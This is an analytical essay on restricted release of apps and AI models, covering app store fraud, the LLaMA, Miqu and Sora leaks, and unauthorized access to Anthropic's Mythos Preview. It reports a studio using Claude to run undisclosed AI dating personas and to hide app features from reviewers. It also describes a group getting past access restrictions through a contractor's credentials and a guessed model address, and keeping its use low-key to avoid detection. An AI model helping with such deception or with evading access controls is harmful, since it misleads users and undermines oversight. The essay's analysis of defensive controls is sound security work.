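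The rule may do more to slow repeat offenders. If Google bans a fraudster's account, any new personal account they open needs two weeks of testing and perhaps another week of review before it can publish anything. A patient fraudster can get around this by preparing several accounts in advance.

Services that supply testers soon appeared. BetaTesting's *Beta testing to ensure you pass your Google Play app review* advertises a package for developers who have to meet the requirement. Testers Community lets developers post links to their closed tests and find testers for free, and it tells them that testers don't need to open the app every day. Neither service is evidence of dishonesty. A student who doesn't know 12 people with Android phones has few other options, and Google suggests recruiting on social media.

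Fraudsters can use the same services. Google checks how many testers enrol and how much they use the app, but strangers who test apps for money or in exchange for a favour can satisfy both conditions without caring what the app is for. Meeting the requirement is a small expense for someone who expects to steal thousands of dollars, while a hobbyist may give up. Solo developers had complained that 20 testers were too many, and Android Authority's *Google quietly made it easier for new developers to release apps* (2024) suggested that some might abandon their apps or choose another platform.

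Business accounts are exempt from the testing rule but need a D-U-N-S number. Android Authority thought Google had probably exempted them because this requirement makes the accounts harder to open. Apple's enterprise program also required a D-U-N-S number, but impostors still got into it in 2019.

Google Play also has an internal testing track for small groups. It has no requirements, and new builds usually reach testers within seconds. Fraudsters have had less reason to exploit it than TestFlight, because Android users can change a setting and install apps from almost anywhere.

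### Android developer verification

Google began restricting those outside installations on 30 September 2026, when it introduced developer verification in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Certified Android phones there, which are those that ship with Google's services, block the normal installation of an app from a participating store unless its developer has registered an identity with Google. The participating stores include Google Play and those run by Samsung, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Honor and Transsion, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). F-Droid, an alternative app store, estimates that certified phones make up more than 95 percent of Android devices outside China.

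Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that Google will extend developer verification worldwide from January 2027 and eventually apply it to every source of apps. At that point, developers who give an app directly to friends will usually have to register too.

Google has also made exceptions to this rule. Users can still install unregistered apps through its "advanced flow", which is deliberately slower and more awkward (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Developers can also install them from a computer with a standard programming tool. Students and hobbyists can open a limited account without paying a fee or providing a government identity document, and can share apps with up to 20 devices, according to Google's *Android developer verification*.

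The advanced flow includes security checkpoints meant to resist scams in which someone pressures the user into installing an app. But scammers like the CryptoRom operators spend weeks winning a victim's trust and can talk the victim through each screen. The rules have been in force for only about two months, in four countries, so it is too early to know how well the checkpoints work. Scammers could also abuse the limited accounts. Twenty phones would be too few for a pirate app store but might be enough for a group that takes tens of thousands of dollars from each victim.

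Verification establishes who published an app but does not assess what the app does. It should therefore help mainly after a ban, when the developer needs a new identity as well as a new account. People can borrow, buy or steal identities, as they did for enterprise certificates, but this is slower and riskier than filling in a form again.

The campaign group Keep Android Open opposes the whole program. It objects that developers will have to pay Google, accept its terms, provide government identification and list all their current and future apps, even if they never use Google's store. It also argues that people bought Android phones on the understanding that they could run whatever software they liked. The advanced flow partly addresses these objections, since owners can still install an unregistered app if they accept the delay. But it does little for developers who have good reasons to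 remain anonymous, because they now have to persuade every user to go through those steps.

### Fraudulent apps that passed full review

For a while, apps that went through the full review were apparently much safer, at least from CryptoRom, as would be expected if beta testing and enterprise signing were the main weakness. Chandraiah said it was generally hard to get malware past Apple's reviewers, and Sophos had followed the fraud for about two years before it found a CryptoRom app in the App Store.

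In February 2023 Sophos reported two fraudulent apps, Ace Pro and MBM_BitScan. Ace Pro's listing described it as a QR code scanner. Sophos believes that the app showed reviewers harmless content, which its operators replaced with a fake trading platform after Apple approved the app. Most of the fraud took place on web pages that the app loaded, which made it hard for reviewers to detect by examining the code. A version of MBM_BitScan also got into Google Play, so both Apple's and Google's reviews had failed to catch it. Both companies removed the apps after Sophos notified them.

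An App Store listing was harder to get, but it saved the operators from having to explain an unusual installation to each victim, and most users trust Apple. Sophos also suggested that the operators might have been responding to Lockdown Mode, an iPhone security setting that blocks the configuration profiles they had relied on. If so, restricting one of the side routes helped push the fraud into the store.

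A much larger case appeared in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a China-based studio had used Claude models to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages for many of the profiles on them. The apps advertised that everyone on them was human, but about three in four profiles belonged to AI personas. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users had to buy coins to keep talking after they used up a quota, and the studio paid real people to handle video calls.

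The studio, which Anthropic labels GTG-15001, documented features that stayed hidden while store reviewers examined an app, including a way to take payments outside the stores' own systems. It also varied the apps' code to make them harder for Apple and Google to link to one another. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave both companies the details, but it didn't report how much users had spent or whether the stores removed the apps.

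The exceptions were still weaker than full review in one important way, because blocked operators could start again more easily. A CryptoRom operator could replace a blocked signature for a couple of hundred dollars, whereas a new App Store app needed a plausible disguise and another approval. That is probably why the operators used the exceptions for two years before turning to the App Store. Closing TestFlight to outsiders in 2021 would have raised their costs, but it might also have sent them sooner to the App Store, where a successful app could reach many more people.

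In both full review and TestFlight, Apple examines an app at one moment, and the developer can change it afterwards, either with a later build that gets less scrutiny or by changing what the app loads from the internet. Tighter entry rules don't address this weakness. The people who caught these frauds had information from after approval. Victims sent Sophos links and described their losses. Anthropic had the messages because the dating apps' personas ran on its models. Even so, the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed how the studio made its money.

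## Early testers who passed on what they were given: LLaMA, Miqu and Sora

The people behind the best-known early leaks of AI models seem mostly to have been who they said they were, whereas the CryptoRom operators had to deceive Apple or buy access from someone who already had it. The leakers included a customer's employee and a group of invited artists, and they shared their access with people who had none.

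### LLaMA and the application form

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta offered researchers the weights because it thought that limited access to large models was holding back research on problems such as bias and misinformation. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence covered only noncommercial research, and Meta decided on each application individually. Academics, industry research labs and people at government and civil-society organisations could apply through a link in the research paper.

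About 4,000 people outside Meta got the model. On Friday 3 March, one week after the announcement, somebody posted a torrent link to it on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent spreads a file among the computers of the people downloading it, so there is no central server to switch off. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

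Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described what happened next in an interview transcript that he posted under the name shawwn (2023). The torrent was going to take him more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. He found the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still downloaded the model from Meta's own servers, at 220 megabytes a second, and Presser told everyone about it.

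Meta disabled the link within two hours, which was quick compared with most of the app cases, but this made no lasting difference because Presser already had the files. About 90 minutes later, he had copied them to a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads. He then changed his download script to fetch them from there. He assumed that thousands of people used it.

Presser believed that the leaker was an approved applicant rather than a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify this person by checking the link in the torrent against its list of links sent out. Meta told reporters only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". That could mean an impostor got through the form or a genuine researcher broke the agreement, so it is unclear whether better identity checks would have helped.

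The Stable Diffusion leak of August 2022 had followed a similar pattern. Stability AI had let approved researchers download the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) put their number at just over a thousand. The weights reached 4chan before the official release, and people used them to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities, according to the AI Incident Database.

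Stability AI published the weights itself on 22 August, so the leak gave people the model only slightly early. Meta, however, hadn't promised a public release of LLaMA.

### Takedown notices and a letter from the Senate

In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, dated 20 March 2023, a contractor acting for the company asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove Presser's repository, llama-dl, on copyright grounds. The contractor also claimed that all or most of the copies other users had made were infringing, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

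According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report, the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright didn't protect the material, and GitHub restored it. Meta doesn't appear to have taken the matter further. The torrents would have kept running even if the removal had been permanent.

Willison reported in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023) that a developer had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, on 12 March, nine days after the leak.

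Meta's licence still restrained people who chose to follow it. A Stanford team had trained Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, but withheld the weights while it talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the AI-education site DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that conscientious researchers would obey the rules while bad actors used the leaked copy. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said Meta had tried to strike a better balance between openness and risk but had ended up "in the worst place of all". The general public still had little access, but any malicious person who looked for the model could find it.

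In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak, which they considered predictable given the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what technical safeguards it had used against redistribution. They also asked whether it had considered giving researchers an API or letting them run the model in a restricted environment that Meta controlled.

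The senators' evidence of harm was fairly mild. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. LLaMA would also write a message to a parent posing as their son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The senators' stronger argument was that future abuse would be harder to stop, because a company can update a hosted model after it discovers abuse but can't update the copies of a leaked one.

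An API would have prevented this leak but also ruled out some of the research Meta wanted. The senators acknowledged that having the full model allows testing and development that are harder with a closed system. They also worried that keeping models closed would entrench the largest companies. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science. It also quoted experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

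### Miqu and the over-enthusiastic employee

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face without explanation. An anonymous 4chan user posted a link to it the same day. The upload specified the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company, and people began to wonder whether the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it can run on weaker hardware. Some suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since it often released models with little or no announcement.

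The model performed well enough to attract many testers. In most community tests it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, and in one benchmark it ranked second to GPT-4, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Someone else soon published an unquantized version.

A few days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post quoted by VentureBeat. Mistral had built the model quickly, by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so that the company could start working with a few selected customers. Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly", and added that the leaked copy carried a watermark, an identifying mark hidden in the file. Mistral may have used the watermark to trace the leak, but Mensch didn't say so in the post.

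Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but he didn't demand a takedown, and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its story. He could be relaxed about the leak because Mistral had newer models and gave many of them away. The leak also brought the company a lot of admiring attention. A developer whose best model had leaked would have been much angrier but would have had few better options. It could have ended the customer's contract or sued, but neither would have retrieved the files.

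### Three hours of Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, in February 2024. It didn't release the model to the public that spring or summer, but it gave about 300 artists free early access. On 26 November, around 20 of them opened it to everyone.

The group set up a Hugging Face page, under the name PR-Puppets, where anyone could enter a prompt and get a video of up to ten seconds. The group did not have a copy of the model. Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the page's code, found that it sent requests directly to OpenAI's API using fixed login details, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The page worked like a reseller's relay, except that the artists charged nothing for access.

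OpenAI ended the public access after about three hours by pausing Sora for all its early users, including the 280 or so who hadn't taken part. By then, visitors had made 217 videos. OpenAI may have paused everyone because it couldn't identify the whole group. The open letter that accompanied the page named some artists but also mentioned "other anonymous Sora testers", so cutting off only the named signatories would have left some of the group with access.

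Sharon Goldman of Fortune noted in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (2024) that a leak of the weights would have been far more damaging. OpenAI opened Sora to paying subscribers on 9 December, so testers who had followed the rules lost access for at most 13 days before they could buy it.

### Breach of trust or answer to unfair terms?

The letter by Elwes, Akten and colleagues, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, objected to artists' unpaid work for OpenAI and to its use of them for publicity. OpenAI had invited the artists as early testers, red teamers (people who look for a system's weaknesses) and creative partners, but they felt it was using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was useful to artists. They wrote that hundreds of people were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, and that a competition would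 reward only a few of them, by screening their films. OpenAI also had to approve every video before an artist could share it, so the program seemed to them more about advertising than expression or criticism. They stressed that they weren't against artists using AI.

OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or even use the tool. It asked only that artists use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details during development. On this view, the group broke a promise. They had accepted free access on known conditions, used it for months, and then given it to strangers, to the detriment of their fellow testers.

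Another tester defended the program in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024). This artist agreed with many points in the letter and thought all generative AI should be open source, but considered OpenAI's terms "more than fair". The testers had no duty to report bugs or promote the company. The competition prizes were low, around $1,500, but entry was optional, and OpenAI had paid for the artist to travel to exhibitions. The artist also rejected the letter's advice to switch to open-source tools, which need hardware and skills that many artists don't have.

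According to the letter, OpenAI had to approve every output before publication, but the Domus contributor remembered being free to publish anything that respected intellectual property. OpenAI's statement doesn't resolve this conflict. Perhaps the rules changed during the program, or different testers had different agreements.

It is also hard to know how many of the other artists were unhappy, because a lack of complaints isn't good evidence of satisfaction when an agreement discourages complaining. André Allen Anjos, a musician in the program, said that most of them didn't share the protesters' view and were "excited about being involved". But Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024) reports that he had signed a non-disclosure agreement that limited what he could say. It also quotes The Washington Post's observation that companies tightly control feedback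 from early testers and that harsh criticism rarely becomes public.

The artists' objection to unpaid work is weaker than their objection to controlled publicity, because testers could stop at any time and some clearly valued the access. If a company shows off its testers' best videos and restricts what they can say about the rest, the public gets a misleading picture of the product, and testers have few ways to correct it. But the artists could have published the letter without giving the public access to the tool, and accepted any penalty for breaking confidentiality, though the letter would probably have received much less attention.

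Two weeks later Elwes, one of the organisers, gave a broader justification in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024), asking why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists if theirs wasn't off limits to OpenAI. Better pay and looser publicity rules would have resolved most of the letter's complaints, but not this one, which is about how OpenAI trains its models. A tester who feels strongly about it may regard almost any terms as illegitimate.

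### What the companies could take back

Meta and OpenAI both acted within hours. OpenAI cut off everyone who was using Sora through the leaked login. Meta disabled a download link, which stopped further downloads from its servers but had no effect on the copies people already had. A faster response would hardly have helped Meta, because the torrent was already circulating when Presser found the link.

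The responses also affected different people. OpenAI's pause hurt honest testers, much as Apple's revocation of Facebook's certificate hurt employees who had nothing to do with the research app. Meta's takedown notices mostly affected people who published openly on GitHub and Hugging Face, where a notice could reach them, because anyone who downloaded LLaMA to write spam had no reason to post it there.

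A model file has no equivalent of the check that lets Apple disable a copied app. A developer could add one to the software that comes with the weights, but people would soon replace that software. Presser had already rewritten parts of the code that Meta supplied with LLaMA, simply because its default settings gave poor results.

How much this matters depends on the model. Presser thought LLaMA's benefits would outweigh its harm by at least ten to one, and *Runaway LLaMA* argued that earlier open models had until then done far more good than harm. Both judgements were about the language models of early 2023 and don't apply to a model that can find and exploit software flaws. A developer also has to decide whether to share the weights before anyone knows everything the model can do.

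All three leaks were also easy to notice, because the people responsible wanted an audience. If a researcher had quietly sold a copy of LLaMA to one buyer, no one would have discussed it on 4chan, and Meta might never have found out. There may be more leaks of that kind than are publicly known.

### What vetting could have predicted

Apple could in principle have rejected the app developer who posed as a Fresno furniture maker. But no check at the start could have detected the Sora artists' grievance, because it arose from the program itself. OpenAI had invited the artists and knew their work, and by their own account they had joined willingly.

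Excluding artists who had criticised technology companies would have been a poor way for OpenAI to choose red teamers, because people who already distrust a company are often the most willing to report that its product is bad. It would also have strengthened the protesters' accusation of art washing.

The Mistral leak came from one employee of a customer. Mistral had presumably checked that the customer was a genuine business with a genuine use for the model. To predict the leak, it would also have had to assess every employee who could copy the file, and even a background check would not show that someone was "over-enthusiastic".

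The large number of recipients also made leaks more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient of a model independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it. With 300 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. It rises to 63 percent with 1,000 recipients, roughly the size of the Stable Diffusion research group, and to 98 percent with LLaMA's 4,000. Better vetting that halved each person's risk would reduce the LLaMA figure only to 86 percent. Cutting the list to a few dozen people would lower the risk much further, but it would also exclude most of the researchers the program was meant to serve.

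Marking each copy, as Mistral did with its watermark, can deter recipients only if they expect to be caught and care about the consequences, such as losing a job or reputation. The LLaMA leaker left a traceable link in the torrent, which suggests carelessness or indifference. The Sora group published many of their own names. Elwes wrote that they had knowingly given up their access and any part in future OpenAI programs, so the threat of revocation could not deter them.

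In the Sora case, a better complaints process might have helped more than stricter vetting. OpenAI could have paid testers, let them publish criticism after a set period, or dealt with objections before they turned into a protest. These measures wouldn't have satisfied everyone, but the protest needed only about 20 people out of 300, and a few concessions might have left the organisers with too little support.

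### How labs share models now

Meta gave up restricting who could have its weights. It released Llama 2 later in 2023 for much broader use, and Plagiarism Today describes its later models as largely open. This removed the reason to leak them, and law-abiding researchers no longer had less access than everyone else. But Meta kept some conditions on what people could do with the models. In 2026 it sent a legal notice to the open-source project Heretic over modified versions of Llama, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Heretic removed the modified versions from the repositories it controlled, but as with LLaMA three years earlier, this did not affect copies held by anyone else.

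Mistral doesn't seem to have retreated either. Goldman (2025) reported in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* that Mensch was promoting a renewed focus on open source in March 2025. Businesses can still run Mistral's models on their own machines, according to the investment research firm Contrary Research. This suits customers who don't want to send their data to an AI company. It adds no risk of a leak when the model is already openly released, but a customer's employee could still leak a private model, as happened with Miqu.

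Developers that consider a model too dangerous to publish have mostly kept it on their own servers, including during previews. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which resembles what the senators proposed to Meta in 2023. The leaks probably weren't the main reason for this practice, since OpenAI chose to host GPT-3 rather than publish it well before anyone leaked LLaMA.

Sending weights to thousands of approved researchers while trying to keep them from everyone else has become hard to defend. Developers shouldn't rely on an application form to prevent a leak they can't tolerate, and if they can tolerate one, they may as well publish the model. Hosting the model instead lets a developer withdraw access later, but the developer must still trust everyone who can use an approved customer's login.

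## Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor's access

Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview from the model's users, but a few people in a private chat group still gained unauthorized access to the model in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. A group member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors helped them. Anthropic had chosen the model's official users carefully, but the contractor had its access for other work.

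### What Project Glasswing offered

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together on 7 April. The model was general-purpose, but its programming skill made it unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. According to Anthropic, the model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human steering.

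Users didn't need much expertise either. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training ran the model overnight and had complete, working exploits by morning.

Anthropic withheld the model because it didn't yet have safeguards that could reliably block such uses. It planned to refine new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. In the meantime, it wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as they could before other developers caught up. In June, it expected many developers to do so within 6 to 12 months.

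Some people doubted that the model was as good as Anthropic claimed. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objected that Anthropic hadn't published how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable, so outsiders couldn't tell how much expert checking its findings needed. Users soon reported results that partly addressed these doubts. Mozilla announced in April that it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

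Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and did not publish a full list. The National Security Agency had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for protecting critical American systems, did not. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* questioned that choice, since the program's purpose was defence.

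### How the group got in

Most public information about the unauthorised access comes from a Bloomberg report of 21 April, based on documents and a person familiar with the matter. The group that gained access used a private Discord channel to gather information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic and had credentials for that job, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

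The group still had to work out where the model was, and a breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI models and give feedback on them, helped it do so. The hacking group Lapsus$ had recently broken into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that a different group had compromised. The hackers reportedly took about four terabytes of data, including job candidates' personal information. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* recounts that several class-action lawsuits followed and that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor.

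Some of the stolen information concerned Anthropic's past practices, including how it named its models. The Discord group used that information to guess the new model's address.

On this account, access required both the contractor employee's credentials, to log in, and the model's address, to know where to send requests. Having both was enough only because some system apparently accepted the credentials for something other than the job they were issued for.

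According to Bloomberg's source, the group had used Mythos Preview regularly since 7 April for jobs such as building simple websites. It avoided security work, reportedly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and the source claimed the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments, and that it had no evidence of activity beyond that vendor or of any effect on its own systems. It didn't publicly confirm the launch-day date, the connection with Mercor or the claim about other models.

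The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos Preview when it spoke to Bloomberg, but much weaker evidence of what its members had done over the previous two weeks. The public has only the group's side of that story. Anthropic may know more, since it keeps logs for its hosted models, but it hasn't published what the group asked the model to do.

The unauthorised users still had access two weeks after the launch, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By 28 April, Anthropic had revoked it and had no other concerns about access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre. The bulletin put the number of unauthorised users at three. It relied on press reports and Anthropic's own statements, and it got the launch date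 wrong by a week, so it isn't strong independent confirmation. If its account is right, the access lasted between two and three weeks.

Agnidipta Sarkar of the security company ColorTokens credited Anthropic with detecting and containing the breach. He appears to be wrong about the detection, because Anthropic described itself as responding to a report. The news came from outside the company, as it did with Facebook's research app.

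### The account in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published a fuller description later in 2026, in a report on the risks from its models. After an outside tip in April, the company found that a flaw had let a few contractors obtain an API key. The contractors worked for data-labelling vendors and used the key to reach models outside their assignments, including Mythos Preview. This access remained possible for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

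This is probably the same incident, since the month, the model and the outside tip all match. Data-labelling staff rate and annotate a model's answers, which a reporter could easily describe as evaluating models. However, Bloomberg's source described one contractor's employee with credentials and a good guess, whereas Anthropic described several contractors and a flaw that yielded a key. If both are about the same access, the guess was only part of how it was gained, and changing the model's address wouldn't have fully fixed the problem.

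The vendors' staff worked on what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge the results. Anthropic had also run 133 million contractor chats there without its bioweapon filters. It had thought hard about which companies should get Mythos Preview, but it admitted that its previous risk report, from February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

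It is hard to tell which of Anthropic's later security changes were a response to the contractor's access. Fortune (2026) reports that from April onwards the company reassigned about 150 product engineers to security and made its systems harder to get into. On 31 August it announced new rules for outside testers, which ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* connects to separate incidents during security evaluations. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a detailed account of how vendors' access changed, named the vendors or said what happened to the contractors involved.

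In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the program, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. The announcement doesn't mention the April incident. Requirements like these make it harder for someone to get in through a partner, but they wouldn't stop someone from getting in through a labelling vendor that was never a partner.

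### Which controls would have helped

The most direct remedy is to grant access separately for each model. The server keeps a list of the models each credential may use and checks it on every request. The server then refuses anyone who guesses a restricted model's address, even if their login is valid for other work.

Access lists take some effort to maintain. Contractors who evaluate models may need new ones every few weeks, often before release. An administrator has to keep updating the lists and will be tempted to grant access to every model at once. The lists have to cover the keys that software uses as well as those of individual people. If the contractors obtained a key that a whole platform used, as the risk report's description might suggest, then limits on their personal accounts wouldn't have mattered.

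Credentials that expire quickly would have helped less. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) quotes Summer Fowler, an adviser to the security research firm, who recommended them along with stricter separation between vendors. A key that lasts an hour is of little use to a thief who sells it the next day, but a current employee can log in again, and a flaw that exposes one key will probably expose another. Short-lived keys would still have made sharing less convenient, because the rest of the group would have needed the insider's help each time a key expired. IANS also advised companies to remove departing contractors promptly. That is sensible, but it wouldn't have applied here because the group's insider was reportedly still employed.

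Fowler also wanted logs that record which model someone used and why, which seem particularly well suited to the Mythos case. The group tried to avoid attention by asking for websites, and a cyberattack classifier would not have flagged those requests. But regular use of a restricted cyber model by a labelling vendor's account with no assignment to use it is suspicious whatever the requests contain. Anthropic could have set an alert for the first such request. Blocking the request would be better, but an alert is a useful backup in case someone misconfigures the block.

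Vendors may have to keep some of these logs themselves. If a vendor's platform sends all its workers' requests through one key, the lab can't tell which worker made which request. The lab would then have to require the vendor to record each worker's activity and let the lab inspect the records. Otherwise, the lab would have much the same trouble identifying users as it does with a reseller relay, even though it had approved the vendor.

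Keeping a model's address secret does little to control access. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in the 1880s that a system should stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key, and a model's address makes a poor key. More than 50 organisations had to know how to reach Mythos Preview, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an estimate that thousands of their employees had access. A long random address would have been much harder to guess than one that followed a pattern, but it would still have ended up in software and logs, and Anthropic couldn't have cut off one person's access without changing the address for everybody.

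Keeping an address secret may deter casual visitors, so there is no reason to advertise it. Anthropic may not have meant to rely on secrecy, and a missing permission check would have had the same effect. Either way, the Mercor breach should have been a warning that outsiders could learn Anthropic's naming habits. Anthropic had also exposed details of Mythos before the launch, in a database that anyone could open.

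### Did restricted release fail?

Several security executives thought the incident discredited controlled release as a whole. Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio said it had "failed at its weakest link", since getting in took only a contractor, a naming pattern and a guess. In *Security Leaders Discuss the Claude Mythos Breach* (Alger, 2026), John Gallagher of Viakoo argued that unauthorised access deeply undermined Glasswing, because attackers who had the model early would be on the same footing as defenders. Heath Renfrow of Fenix24 added that it didn't matter that the group seemed to be acting out of curiosity, because Anthropic had still lost control of the model. All three executives' companies sell security products, and Varadarajan recommended the kind that Acalvio makes, though their arguments could still be right.

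David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was "bound to happen" with so many people at the partner companies. A leak did happen, but apparently not through them. Cutting the number of partners from 50 to ten would have made a leak through them less likely, but it would have left the contractor's route open. Lindner also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. There is no public evidence for this, but it is a reasonable assumption for a company planning its defences, because a state-backed group would have had better resources and would not have wanted to show a reporter its access.

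The unauthorized access seems to have had few consequences. Perhaps three people used the model, nobody has connected them with an attack, and Anthropic could cut off their access because they had no copy of the weights. Diana Kelley of Noma Security thought the incident looked like a failure at the boundary between trusted environments rather than a compromise of Anthropic's core systems. The Next Web similarly judged in April that the access undermined the logic of restricted release "without entirely defeating it".

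That seems about right for the program, which was meant to gain time. Its partners still had the model for months before the public got anything comparable, and they found thousands of serious flaws. Even with a leak to three hobbyists, the restricted release was better than releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April, which would have removed that head start, or giving it to nobody, which would have left the flaws in place until another developer's model found them.

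Anthropic was lucky that the three users did nothing harmful with the model. They kept their use harmless partly to avoid losing access, and the public accounts don't suggest that any technical barrier would have stopped them from asking for exploits. Anthropic had found thousands of vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview in only a few weeks, and this group had it for at least two weeks. Criminals with the same access might have been caught if they used it heavily, since a large search for flaws takes a lot of computing and somebody might have questioned the bill. But if they had looked for a single flaw in one widely used product, the traffic could have been small enough to miss, and they would still have known about the flaw after their access was revoked.

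## Government approval of early-access customers in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. By the end of June, the US government was helping to decide who could use the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, under a policy that was supposed to be voluntary.

### The June order

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed the executive order behind the policy, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concerns "covered frontier models", AI models whose hacking ability passes a threshold. Officials set the threshold through a classified testing process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass it.

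Trump's order gave officials 60 days to design a framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could volunteer to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days, and could work with officials to select the "trusted partners" that would get early access. News reports such as *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) generally described the 30 days as coming before public release. The order instead places them before release to the other trusted partners, so the government would get a model before any bank or security firm on the list. The order also bars officials from treating it as authority for mandatory licensing.

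### Why a rule about nationality affected everyone

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. The directive required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

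Anthropic suspended both models for all users because the directive took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because it would have left a French engineer in Boston with access and cut off an American in Paris.

Anthropic couldn't tell which users the rule covered. It could have guessed from payment details or location, but each wrong guess would have broken the rule. Business accounts were harder still, because the customer is a company whose staff may come from dozens of countries. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have asked the roughly 200 firms with access to Mythos through Glasswing to sort their users by citizenship. That was hardly possible for Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions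 of people.

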